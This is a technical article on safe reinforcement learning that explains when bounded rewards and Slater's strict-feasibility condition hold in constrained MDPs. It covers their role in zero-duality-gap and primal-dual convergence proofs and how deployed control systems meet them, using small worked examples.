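# Bounded rewards and strictly feasible policies in safe reinforcement learning: when the assumptions hold and what happens when they fail

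## Constrained reinforcement learning and its two standard assumptions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on what the agent may damage, use up or risk. Its standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a sequential decision problem in which a policy maximizes expected reward while keeping one or more expected costs within set limits. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) traces the model to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman and lists autonomous driving, healthcare and robotics among the fields that need it.

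Most proofs of guarantees for CMDPs rely on two assumptions: every reward and cost lies between fixed finite limits, and some policy satisfies every constraint by a positive margin.

### The constrained problem

A Markov decision process consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns to each state a probability for each action. Every step yields a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards: with γ = 0.95, a reward twenty steps ahead counts for about 36% of an immediate one. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward:

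V_r(π) = expected value of r(s_0, a_0) + γ r(s_1, a_1) + γ² r(s_2, a_2) + …

The constrained version adds a cost c(s, a) for each step. The same formula with c in place of r gives the expected discounted cost V_c(π). The budget d is the largest expected cost the constraint allows, and the problem is to

maximize V_r(π) over all policies π, subject to V_c(π) ≤ d.

A problem with several constraints has costs c_1, …, c_m and budgets d_1, …, d_m. A policy is feasible if it meets every constraint, possibly exactly at the limit. A cost can measure money, energy or wear. It can also be 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, in which case V_c is roughly the discounted probability of failure. Each budget limits only an expected total, so a single step can still have a high cost.

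*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the example of a factory with a carbon budget. The state is the warehouse stock (0 to 8 units) and whether demand is low or high. Each day the factory chooses how many units to make, up to three, and whether to use dirty or clean energy. Dirty energy costs 2 per unit and emits 3 tons of carbon dioxide; clean energy costs 5 and emits half a ton. Each unit sells for 10. The reward is the day's profit, and the constraint cost is the day's emissions. The budget is 31.35 discounted tons, which is 30% of what the most profitable policy would emit without a budget. That unconstrained policy earns 273.0 in discounted profit, while the best policy within the budget earns 186.4. The policy within the budget randomizes between dirty and clean energy in one state.

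Constrained problems typically call for randomized policies. An ordinary finite Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning it picks one action per state. With a constraint, however, the limit can fall between the constraint values of two deterministic policies, and a mixture of the two then meets it exactly. With K constraints, a mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic policies is enough.

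Much of the theory describes a policy by where it spends its time. The occupancy measure of π is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state and action:

x_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t · Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

Rewards and costs are linear in the occupancy measure x_π, since V_r(π) is the sum of x_π(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ, and likewise for V_c. They are not linear in the action probabilities, because changing the agent's behavior in one state alters which states it reaches afterwards. When there are finitely many states and actions, rewriting the problem in terms of x turns it into a linear program, which has well-understood theory and fast solvers.

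### A two-action example

A much smaller problem than the factory illustrates most of the effects of the two assumptions. It has one state and one decision. The careful action has reward 0 and cost 0.1, and the fast action has reward 1 and cost 1. Let p be the probability of choosing the fast action. A single decision involves no discounting, so V_r = p and V_c = 0.1 + 0.9p.

With a budget of d = 0.2, the constraint 0.1 + 0.9p ≤ 0.2 allows p up to 1/9, so the best policy plays fast with probability 1/9 and has an expected reward of 1/9. Always playing careful uses half the budget, and always playing fast would use five times the budget.

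A strictly feasible policy stays under budget on every constraint, and its margin ξ is the amount by which it does so. Here, always playing careful is strictly feasible with ξ = 0.1. If the budget drops to d = 0.1, that policy is still feasible, but no policy has any margin. At d = 0.05, no policy is feasible.

### Putting a price on cost

Most algorithms for CMDPs fold the constraint into the reward. They use the Lagrangian

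L(π, λ) = V_r(π) + λ (d − V_c(π)),

where the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 is a price per unit of cost. For a fixed price, finding the best policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc, and any standard method can attack it. The difficulty moves to finding the right price.

In the two-action example with d = 0.2, the Lagrangian is 0.1λ + p(1 − 0.9λ). If λ is below 10/9, the best response is always to play fast, and if λ is above 10/9, it is always to play careful. At λ = 10/9, every policy scores 1/9, the optimal value of the constrained problem. This λ therefore gives the optimal value but does not identify an optimal policy, because always playing fast also scores 1/9 and far exceeds the constraint limit.

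The best price is also the marginal value of the budget. In Rawat's factory it is 1.20, so a slightly larger carbon budget would raise discounted profit by about 1.20 per extra discounted ton.

A primal-dual method searches for policy and price together. It improves the policy at the current price, then changes the price according to the violation:

λ ← max(0, λ + α (V_c(π) − d)), with step size α.

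The update raises the Lagrange multiplier when emissions exceed the budget and lowers it when they fall below. Rawat ran this update on the factory with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. The multiplier settled at 1.40, above the exact value of 1.20. Emissions averaged 28.44, below the budget of 31.35, and profit was 178.4. The learned policy was deterministic, so it only approximated the randomized optimum.

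### The two assumptions, stated

The bounded-rewards assumption is that some finite number B satisfies |r(s, a)| ≤ B and |c(s, a)| ≤ B for every state, action and cost function. Every value then lies between −B/(1 − γ) and B/(1 − γ). With B = 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can have a value above 100, for reward or for cost. Many papers fix the range in advance. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) applies the same limits to each noisy observation of a reward, which is a stronger assumption than limiting its average.

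Slater's condition, a term from convex optimization, is the existence of a strictly feasible policy. Formally, there is a policy π̄ and a number ξ > 0 such that

V_{c_i}(π̄) ≤ d_i − ξ for every constraint i.

A single policy must satisfy all the constraints strictly. The Slater constant is the largest margin a policy can achieve, defined as the maximum over policies of the smallest gap d_i − V_{c_i}(π). In the two-action example with d = 0.2, it is 0.1.

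Many authors instead write constraints as lower bounds. Lu and colleagues, for instance, require a good quantity, such as the connectivity of a wireless network, to be at least some threshold. Negating both the quantity and the threshold turns them into a cost and a budget without changing the margin.

Neither assumption implies the other. The two-action example with d = 0.1 has bounded rewards but no strictly feasible policy, and a problem with unbounded rewards can have a strictly feasible policy with a large safety margin.

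### Three kinds of claim

Zero duality gap is a property of the problem, independent of any algorithm or data. It means that the optimal value of the Lagrangian dual, min over λ of max over π of L(π, λ), equals the optimal value of the constrained problem. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved this for discounted problems with continuous states and actions, assuming both bounded rewards and Slater's condition. Later papers often adopt both assumptions along with the theorem. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, a 2025 paper on agents that weigh bad outcomes more heavily, does so in one of its proofs, after showing that its transformed rewards are still bounded.

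A zero duality gap does not always require both assumptions. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) studies problems that score a policy by its long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum. For a broad class of these problems with finitely many states and actions, it proves that the duality gap is zero whenever some policy satisfies the constraints, even if no policy satisfies them with a margin. It uses Slater's condition only afterwards, to bound the optimal multiplier for its learning algorithm.

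A convergence guarantee means that an algorithm's output approaches the best feasible value at a stated rate. Lu and colleagues point out that for primal-dual methods, the output covered by the guarantee is typically a mixture policy, which requires storing every policy from training and drawing one at random for each use.

In the two-action example, suppose the algorithm plays the best response to the current Lagrange multiplier in every round. A round of fast exceeds the budget by 0.8 and raises the multiplier by 0.8α. A round of careful stays under the budget by 0.1 and lowers the multiplier by 0.1α. The multiplier therefore hovers around 10/9, with about eight careful rounds for each fast one, which is the right mixture. But each round's policy is either always careful or always fast, so an engineer who stops training and deploys the latest policy may get the fast one, which uses five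 times the budget.

Lu and colleagues show this kind of oscillation in an experiment with one state and two actions, where a widely used primal-dual method keeps oscillating while their own method settles. Their remedy includes a small bonus for randomness in the policy, which makes the best policy for each value of the Lagrange multiplier unique. They proved that the final policy of their primal-dual method comes within order ε of the best reward and of satisfying the constraints after roughly 1/ε^3.5 policy updates. A variant that nearly optimizes the policy for the current multiplier before each multiplier update needs roughly 1/ε². Both results assume Slater's condition.

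A bound on constraint violation limits how far over budget the agent goes, and when. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) distinguishes two standards for the policy an algorithm returns at the end. The relaxed standard lets the policy exceed the budget d by a small ε, so V_c ≤ d + ε, while the zero-violation standard requires V_c ≤ d. Both require reward within ε of the best feasible policy's.

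Other guarantees cover the learning period and usually come with a limit on regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best feasible policy. Liu and colleagues sum the difference between cost and budget over all episodes (complete runs of the task), so low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones. Eight careful episodes and one fast one then count as no violation. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) requires the expected cost to stay within budget in every episode, with high probability. An agent could then never commit to the fast action for an episode, although it could still play it with probability 1/9.

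The term "strict feasibility" has two meanings in this literature. Liu and colleagues use it for the zero-violation target, as do Wei, Li and Yang (2025) in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* and the earlier *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022). In those papers it describes the policy the algorithm returns, not the assumption that a strictly feasible policy exists, which the theorems for this target also make. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, use it both ways, first for the zero-violation target and later for the assumption that the Slater constant is positive.

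### A margin that exists and a margin someone knows

Slater's condition requires only that a strictly feasible policy exist, but algorithms often also require a value for the margin by which such a policy satisfies the constraints. Lu and colleagues assume existence, but their method confines the multiplier to a range whose upper end depends on the margin, so the user has to supply a value for it. Yu and colleagues explicitly assume that the size of a margin is known but the policy achieving it is not. Liu and colleagues list the Slater constant among the inputs to their algorithm. Buckley and colleagues concede that this constant is hard to estimate in practice, but note that any positive lower bound can replace it if the sample requirements are adjusted to match.

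To stay within budget from the first episode, the learner needs different knowledge. Zuo and Stradi give it a strictly feasible policy and upper bounds on that policy's expected costs. This gives the learner one margin but not the largest, which may be much bigger. In the two-action example with d = 0.2, an operator might know only that playing fast one time in ten is safe. That policy has an expected cost of 0.19 and a margin of 0.01, a tenth of the margin from always playing careful. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm uses the known policy as a fallback while it searches for a safer one, and it finds a policy with at least half the largest margin without exceeding the budget during the search.

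In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner starts with neither a safe policy nor its costs. The algorithm first estimates a strictly safe policy, and the guarantee that every policy is safe applies only after that phase. Assuming only that a strictly safe policy exists can also be too weak when the constraint changes. In *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026), the constraint depends on a parameter that an outer optimization keeps changing, and the paper assumes one margin that holds for every value of the parameter.

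Even a known margin may be too small to be useful. The two-action example with d = 0.1001 satisfies Slater's condition, but only with ξ = 0.0001. The usual upper bound on the multiplier grows as the margin shrinks, so the theorems still apply but their guarantees are very weak.

The same goes for bounded rewards. To prove zero duality gap, Paternain and colleagues need only assume that some bound exists. Using an algorithm designed for rewards between 0 and 1 requires knowing the actual limits, so that the rewards can be rescaled to that range. Even a known bound can be too large to be useful. Any finite reward stored as a standard double-precision number is below about 1.8 × 10^308, but a guarantee that scales with that bound is too loose to rule anything out.

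## What strict feasibility and bounded rewards do in the proofs

Proofs for primal-dual methods usually show that the duality gap is zero, bound the optimal Lagrange multiplier, and then use that bound to limit how far the learned policy can exceed the budget. They rely on bounded rewards at every step, and on a strictly feasible policy mainly to bound the multiplier. In problems with finitely many states and actions, the duality gap is zero even without a strictly feasible policy.

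### The best reward as a function of the budget

Paternain and colleagues proved their zero-duality-gap theorem for closed and bounded sets of states and actions and for all randomized policies. Let D(λ) be the largest value of the Lagrangian L(π, λ) over all policies. The first half of the theorem, which needs no assumptions, is that D(λ) is never below the optimal value of the constrained problem. This holds because a feasible policy has d − V_c(π) ≥ 0, so its Lagrangian value is at least V_r(π). The second half, which is harder to prove, is that the smallest D(λ) equals that optimal value.

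Their proof looks at how the optimal value changes with the budget. Let

v(b) = max V_r(π) over all policies with V_c(π) ≤ b,

and set v(b) = −∞ if no policy meets the budget b. This is the perturbation function. In the two-action example, v is −∞ below b = 0.1, rises in a straight line from 0 at b = 0.1 to 1 at b = 1, and stays at 1 from there on.

For a multiplier λ, D(λ) is the height at b = d of the lowest straight line with slope λ that lies on or above the graph of v. A zero duality gap means that such lines can come arbitrarily close to the graph at b = d.

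If the graph of v has a dent at d, no line that stays on or above the graph can touch it there. For example, if the agent in the two-action example could use only deterministic policies, v would be a step function, equal to 0 from b = 0.1 up to b = 1 and equal to 1 from then on. With d = 0.2, the best feasible reward would be 0, but the lowest such line would have height 1/9 at d, so the duality gap would be 1/9. Allowing randomized policies removes the dent and therefore the gap.

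### Why the graph has no dents

The main step in the proof is to show that v is concave, meaning that its graph never dips below the straight line between two of its points. If π_1 is an optimal policy for one budget and π_2 is an optimal policy for another, the proof requires that for every weight μ between 0 and 1, some policy has a reward and a cost that are both the weighted averages of theirs.

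An agent that tosses a weighted coin once, before the first step, and then follows π_1 or π_2 throughout has exactly these averages. But it needs to remember the coin toss, and a policy in a CMDP depends only on the current state. Averaging the action probabilities of π_1 and π_2 removes the need for memory but can change the averages. Suppose a corridor has two doors in a row, and at each door the agent either goes through or quits. π_1 always goes through and π_2 always quits. A single fair coin toss between them gets the agent through both doors half the time. Averaged action probabilities give it an even chance at each door, so it gets through both only a quarter of the time.

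The right policy comes from averaging the occupancy measures of π_1 and π_2. In each state, it chooses each action in proportion to that action's share of the average. In the corridor, it goes through the first door with probability 1/2. If it reaches the second door, it goes through with probability 1, because only π_1 ever reaches that door. It gets through both doors half the time, like the coin toss.

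This construction always works for discounted problems because any average of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy, so the set of occupancy measures is convex. Paternain and colleagues take the set's convexity and compactness from a 1988 paper by Vivek Borkar. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* proves both properties for continuous states. Discounting helps with compactness because the steps from time m onward together carry a share γ^m of the total weight under every policy. With γ = 0.95, the steps after the first hundred carry about 0.6%.

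### Where the proof uses bounded rewards

The argument above also requires reward and cost to be linear in the occupancy measure, and Paternain and colleagues use bounded rewards to prove this. V_r(π) is the expected value of an infinite sum, whereas the occupancy formula adds up the expected values of the separate steps, and the two can differ. The dominated convergence theorem guarantees that they are equal if some quantity with a finite expected value bounds the absolute value of every partial sum. When |r| ≤ B, the constant B/(1 − γ) is such a bound on every run. The proof applies the theorem twice, first to move the expectation inside the sum over time and then to combine all time steps into a single measure.

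Without a bound on rewards, a policy's true value can differ from the sum of the expected discounted rewards at each step. In a gambler's doubling strategy, for example, the gambler bets on a fair coin until the first win, with discounted stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each bet has an expected value of 0, so the sum over all steps is 0. But the first win comes eventually with probability 1 and recovers all earlier losses plus 1, so the policy's true value is 1. The stakes before discounting grow like (2/γ)^t, so no finite B bounds them.

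Bounded rewards are sufficient for the exchange but not necessary. It is also valid if the expected sum of absolute discounted rewards is finite, which can hold for unbounded rewards when large values are rare enough.

### Where the proof uses the strictly feasible policy

A concave function is continuous inside the range where it is finite, but it can jump at the edge. Under Slater's condition, some policy has cost at most d − ξ, so v is finite on both sides of d and cannot jump there.

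Paternain and colleagues cover this step in one line by citing the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, a known result that a concave perturbation function and Slater's condition together imply a zero duality gap. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) spells out the step for a related control problem, where Slater's condition makes the perturbation function finite for all small changes in the constraint. This finiteness yields the semicontinuity (the absence of a harmful jump) that strong duality requires.

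Such a jump is possible even with bounded rewards. Suppose a machine can run at any speed a from 0 to 1. The cost is a, and the reward is 1 at any positive speed and 0 at a standstill. With a budget of 0, the machine has to stand still, so the best reward is 0. For any multiplier λ, though, the reward minus λa is almost 1 at a small enough speed, so D(λ) is at least 1. The duality gap is 1, the entire range of the reward. Any positive budget gives the problem a margin and closes the gap.

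Lu and colleagues give a shorter proof of the theorem. They rewrite the problem over occupancy measures, which makes it convex. Each policy has the same costs as its occupancy measure, so Slater's condition still holds, and the result then follows from a textbook theorem on convex optimization.

The theorem gives no method for computing D(λ). Paternain and colleagues tested this computation on a grid with two bridges between the start and the goal. The shortest route crossed an unsafe bridge, which the constraint required the agent to avoid with 99% probability. When they found the best route for each multiplier exactly, using Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, the duality gap effectively vanished. The gap shrank more slowly when they replaced the exact solution with a single policy-gradient step.

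### The bound on the multiplier

Let π* be an optimal policy, λ* an optimal multiplier, and π̄ a strictly feasible policy with margin ξ. A zero duality gap means that D(λ*) = V_r(π*). Since D(λ*) is the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies, it is at least the Lagrangian value of π̄:

V_r(π*) = D(λ*) ≥ V_r(π̄) + λ* (d − V_c(π̄)) ≥ V_r(π̄) + λ* ξ.

Rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (V_r(π*) − V_r(π̄)) / ξ.

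Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, prove the bound by limiting its numerator, which is the reward the agent loses by following the strictly feasible policy instead of the optimal one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this loss is at most 1/(1 − γ), so λ* ≤ 1/((1 − γ)ξ).

A margin alone does not cap the multiplier. If the fast action in the two-action example had reward R instead of 1, the optimal multiplier at d = 0.2 would be R/0.9, which grows without limit as R increases, while the margin stays at 0.1. Bounding the rewards is not enough by itself either, because the margin can be arbitrarily small.

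On the graph of v, the optimal multiplier is the slope at d, and the right-hand side of the bound is the slope of the line from the strictly feasible policy's point to the optimum. Because v is concave, the second slope is at least as large as the first. In the two-action example, the graph is straight between these points, so the bound is exact. Always playing careful has reward 0 and margin 0.1, which gives a bound of (1/9)/0.1 = 10/9 = λ*. An algorithm designer who does not know the optimal reward has to replace the numerator with the largest possible difference in reward, 1, which gives a bound of 10.

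The bound can be loose in less artificial problems too, such as Rawat's factory. Producing nothing emits nothing, which leaves a margin of 31.35 tons. If producing nothing also earned nothing, the bound would be 186.4/31.35, or about 5.9, compared with the exact multiplier of 1.20.

Ding and colleagues call Slater's condition "mild in practice", because operators usually know a policy that easily satisfies the constraint. That supports the assumption that a margin exists, but the bound depends on how large the margin is.

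The bound carries over to several harder cases:

- With several constraints, it limits the sum of the multipliers, provided π̄ meets all the constraints with margin ξ. *Gradient-Free Methods for Stochastic Convex Optimization with Stochastic Functional Constraints* (2026) states this version for general convex problems.
- Algorithms only find approximately optimal multipliers, and these are bounded too. If D(λ) is within δ of its minimum, the same derivation gives the old bound plus δ/ξ. *Descent With Approximate Multipliers is Enough* (2015) relies on a general form of this fact.
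- When rewards, costs and dynamics change between episodes, each episode has its own optimal multiplier. Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, bound all of them at once by assuming a single known margin that is achievable in every episode. The policy that achieves it can differ from one episode to the next.

Changing the reward can also increase the numerator. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* replaces a reward r with t − max(0, t − r)/β, where t is a fixed reference level and β is a risk parameter. If r and t lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the new reward can have a range as large as 20, so the guaranteed cap on the multiplier can be twenty times as high for the same margin.

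### From a price interval to a bound on violations

Ding and colleagues use the bound to keep the multiplier λ in a finite range. Their method updates the policy by natural policy gradient, a form of gradient ascent that accounts for how parameter changes affect the action probabilities. After each multiplier update, it clips λ to the interval from 0 to 2/((1 − γ)ξ), whose upper end is twice the bound.

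Other settings use the same interval with a different cap on the reward. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization*, study episodes of H steps, and Yu and colleagues study long-run averages. With rewards between 0 and 1, the intervals are:

| Objective | Largest possible difference in reward | Interval for λ |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | 1/(1 − γ) | 0 to 2/((1 − γ)ξ) |
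| Sum over H steps | H | 0 to 2H/ξ |
| Long-run average | 1 | 0 to 2/ξ |

The factor of 2 makes it possible to detect violations. At λ*, a policy far over budget can match the optimal Lagrangian value, as always playing fast does in the two-action example. With a multiplier above λ*, any policy over budget falls short of that value.

Ding and colleagues make this precise in a lemma. Let x be the amount by which a policy π exceeds the budget, with x = 0 if it is feasible. Suppose that C ≥ 2λ* and that

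V_r(π*) − V_r(π) + C x ≤ E

for some error E. Then x ≤ 2E/C.

The line of slope λ* through the optimum lies above the graph of v, so exceeding the budget by x gains at most λ*x in reward. Substituting V_r(π*) − V_r(π) ≥ −λ*x into the condition gives (C − λ*)x ≤ E. Since C is at least 2λ*, the difference C − λ* is at least C/2, so x ≤ 2E/C. For the policy that always plays fast, with C = 20/9, the error E is 8/9 and the lemma's bound is 0.8, which equals the violation.

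What remains is to show that the algorithm makes E small. Ding and colleagues run it for T rounds and combine two inequalities. The first limits how much worse the policies do, on average, than π* at the multipliers the algorithm actually used. The second limits how much those multipliers lose against any fixed multiplier in the interval. It relies on bounded costs, because a single huge violation could throw the multiplier far off in one update. Adding the two inequalities gives, for every λ in the interval,

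average reward shortfall + λ × average violation ≤ an error that shrinks like 1/√T.

If the average violation is positive, setting λ to the top of the interval makes the left-hand side match the lemma's condition. The convexity of occupancy measures then comes in a second time: some single policy has exactly the average reward and the average cost of the T policies, so the lemma applies to it. The result is an average reward shortfall of at most 7/((1 − γ)²√T) and an average violation of at most

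(2/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1 − γ)²√T).

When the margin ξ is small, halving it roughly doubles the bound on the violation. The bound applies to the average violation over rounds, so individual policies can exceed it.

The multiplier bound also makes it possible to remove the remaining violation by tightening the budget by a small δ and running the algorithm on the tightened problem. If δ is less than ξ/2, at least half the margin remains, so the new optimal multiplier is at most 2/((1 − γ)ξ). Tightening therefore lowers the best achievable reward by at most 2δ/((1 − γ)ξ). With enough rounds, the average cost stays within the original budget.

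Clipping is not the only way to keep the multiplier finite. Suppose the policy in each round comes within e of maximizing the Lagrangian at the current λ. It must then score at least as well as π̄, up to e, which gives

λ (d − V_c(π)) ≥ λξ − (V_r(π) − V_r(π̄)) − e.

Once λ exceeds (largest possible reward difference + e)/ξ, the right-hand side is positive, so the policy is under budget and the next update lowers λ. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) uses this argument to bound the multipliers from above, without clipping, for teams of agents with shared constraints. Its analysis uses the expected violation in each round and leaves out the noise in measured violations.

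The multiplier also affects how much a neural network can lose compared with unrestricted policies. Paternain and colleagues consider a family of policies that can match any policy's action probabilities to within ν in every state. With rewards and costs bounded by B, they show that the restriction lowers the optimal dual value by at most

(1 + λ_ν) B ν / (1 − γ),

where λ_ν is the optimal multiplier after tightening the budget by Bν/(1 − γ). With B = 1, γ = 0.99 and ν = 0.01, the budget tightens by 1. If no policy has a margin of 1, the tightened problem is infeasible, λ_ν is infinite, and the bound is empty. A margin can thus be large enough for the exact theorem and too small for the version with neural networks.

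### Finite problems without a margin

With finitely many states and actions, the CMDP is a linear program because the possible occupancy measures form a polytope. *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012) notes that "Linear programming duality does not depend on the Slater condition." So if at least one policy is feasible, the duality gap is zero and some finite multiplier is optimal.

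This is because the graph of v for a linear program consists of finitely many straight pieces. It cannot jump or become vertical at the edge of the feasible range, so a line of finite slope always touches it at d.

The margin does less in this case. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) obtains an optimal multiplier from linear programming duality and uses the margin only to bound it. Obtaining the multiplier is harder for the long-run averages that Yu and colleagues study, because the set of achievable occupancy measures can be missing points on its boundary and need not be convex. They show that the set still contains the interior and every corner of a polytope, which is enough for the constrained problem and its dual to have the same values as a linear program. It is unclear whether this extends to problems in which the agent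 can get stuck in separate groups of states, and the question remains open for infinite state spaces.

Without a margin, finite optimal multipliers exist but have no upper bound. In the two-action example with d = 0.2, the only optimal multiplier is 10/9. With d = 0.1, which leaves no margin, the Lagrangian is p(1 − 0.9λ), where p is the probability of playing fast. Its maximum over p is 0, the correct optimal value, for every λ ≥ 10/9.

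The same happens in any feasible problem with one constraint, no margin and a finite optimal multiplier. No policy has a cost below d, so increasing λ never raises the Lagrangian of any policy. Every multiplier above an optimal one is therefore also optimal.

This affects training when cost estimates are noisy. At d = 0.2, a high multiplier makes the agent play careful, which is 0.1 under budget, so the average update lowers the multiplier. At d = 0.1, playing careful uses the budget exactly, so the average update is zero and nothing corrects the changes caused by noise. The multiplier's typical distance from 1.11 then grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

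An equality constraint never has a margin, because it amounts to an upper and a lower limit at the same value. Suppose the expected cost in the two-action example must be exactly 0.2. If λ_1 is the multiplier for the upper limit and λ_2 the multiplier for the lower limit, any nonnegative pair with λ_1 − λ_2 = 10/9 is optimal. Rounded to two decimals, (1.11, 0) and (1001.11, 1000) are two such pairs.

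In general optimization, the set of optimal Lagrange multipliers is bounded exactly when the Mangasarian-Fromovitz condition holds, which for convex problems with inequality constraints amounts to Slater's condition. *On the behavior of Lagrange multipliers* (Haeser, Hinder and Ye, 2019) reports unbounded sets in 64 of the 95 linear programs in NETLIB, a standard test collection. These programs are not CMDPs, so the share is weak evidence about safe reinforcement learning, but it shows that practical optimization problems often lack a margin.

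An algorithm can avoid huge multipliers even when the set of optimal multipliers is unbounded. Haeser and colleagues ran two solvers on a problem with the constraints x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 1, each loosened by 10^−8. In IPOPT, a widely used solver, the multipliers peaked at about 10,000 in the fourth iteration and fell to 9 in the fifth. The second solver, which reduces constraint violations at the same rate as its other errors, kept them below 1.5.

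A finite optimal multiplier can also be very large. If the two-action example gains a third action with reward 0.5 and cost 0.1001, the smallest optimal multiplier at d = 0.1 is 0.5/0.0001 = 5,000, even though all rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1. Linear programming guarantees that the multiplier is finite, but does not bound it in terms of the reward range and discount factor alone.

### Continuous actions without a margin

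With continuous actions, even a finite optimal multiplier can disappear. Let the agent make one decision, an action a between 0 and 1, with reward a, cost a² and budget ε. Randomizing does not help, because a steady action earns the most for a given expected cost. The best action is therefore a = √ε, and v(ε) = √ε. The optimal multiplier is the slope of this curve,

λ* = 1/(2√ε).

The action a = 0 has zero cost, so the margin is ε. Its reward is also zero, so the bound on the multiplier is √ε/ε = 1/√ε, twice the true value.

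| Budget ε | Best reward | Optimal multiplier | Bound from the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 50 | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | none | none |

At ε = 0 the only feasible policy is a = 0, with reward 0. For a multiplier λ of at least 1/2, the best response is a = 1/(2λ), and D(λ) = 1/(4λ). D(λ) approaches 0 as λ grows, so the duality gap is zero. But D(λ) doesn't equal 0 at any finite λ, because the curve √ε has infinite slope at ε = 0.

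A primal-dual method with exact best responses would keep raising the multiplier λ forever, by α/(4λ²) per round, so λ would grow roughly like the cube root of the number of rounds. With a step size of α = 0.1, λ is only about 42 after a million rounds, and the agent still plays a ≈ 0.012 instead of 0.

Rounding the actions to a grid makes the problem a linear program again, so a finite multiplier exists. On a grid with spacing h, the smallest optimal multiplier at ε = 0 is 1/h, which is 100 for a spacing of 0.01 and 1,000 for a spacing of 0.001. Every computer works with a finite grid, so a finite multiplier always exists in principle, but it grows without limit as the grid becomes finer.

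A theorem in *A Measure-Theoretic Formulation of Behavioral Systems* (Preciado, 2026) covers this kind of problem more generally. It applies to control over a fixed number of steps, with closed and bounded sets of states and actions, continuous dynamics and continuous costs. Under these conditions, feasibility alone ensures that an optimal solution exists and that the duality gap is zero. Strict feasibility is needed only to guarantee a finite optimal multiplier. The theorem doesn't cover the machine whose reward jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as it moves, because that reward isn't continuous.

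The duality gap can be zero even without both standard assumptions. *On Linear Programming for Constrained and Unconstrained Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes* (2019) proves this for a class of average-cost problems with unbounded costs and without Slater's condition. Multipliers whose dual values approach the optimum can still diverge, and the paper uses a separate condition to keep them bounded. If they diverge, the dual values still converge to the correct optimal value, but a primal-dual method has no finite interval in which to search for the multiplier.

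## Whether deployed control systems and online services meet the assumptions

Rewards in physical control systems are usually bounded because fans, valves and heaters have a maximum output and temperatures stay within a physical range, whereas revenue in online services has no such limit. Whether a strictly feasible policy exists depends mostly on how engineers write the constraint. A spending budget leaves a margin if the system can choose to spend nothing, but a rule such as "no collisions" leaves no margin, however cautious the controller is. Several deployed systems do not need a strictly feasible policy because they apply a fixed penalty to violations and have no formal budget.

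### The cautious controller

Ding and colleagues share the usual defense of Slater's condition, which is that engineers usually know a strictly feasible policy already. A house has a thermostat, a server room has its old cooling controls, and an advertiser can stop bidding. For self-driving cars, *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* suggests a conservative rule-based controller that puts collision avoidance first and enforces strict speed limits.

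The defense holds up well in data centers. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a learned controller in two server rooms of a commercial data center in China. The main safety limit is 25°C in the cold aisles, the corridors from which the servers draw air. In a comparison over two 14-day periods, the old controllers also kept these aisles below 25°C. An operator who wanted a larger margin below the limit could have run the fans faster.

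With a single constraint, the largest possible margin is the budget d minus the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. For common types of constraint, this works out as follows:

| Constraint | Example | Largest margin |
|---|---|---|
| Budget with a free fallback | Advertising spend of at most d | d |
| Budget on a cost that no policy avoids entirely | Hours outside a comfort range | d minus the lowest achievable cost |
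| Zero budget on a cost that is never negative | No collisions | 0 at best |
| Equality | Output must equal demand | 0 |
| Floor at the current system's level | Quality no worse than today's | The largest achievable improvement in quality |
| Several constraints together | Low risk and timely arrival | The largest slack that one policy has in all of them |

### Budgets with a fallback

Spending limits are the easiest case. In *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (2025), once the learner has spent its budget, it plays a null action for the remaining rounds. If the null action costs nothing, a policy that always plays it has V_c = 0, so the margin is the whole budget.

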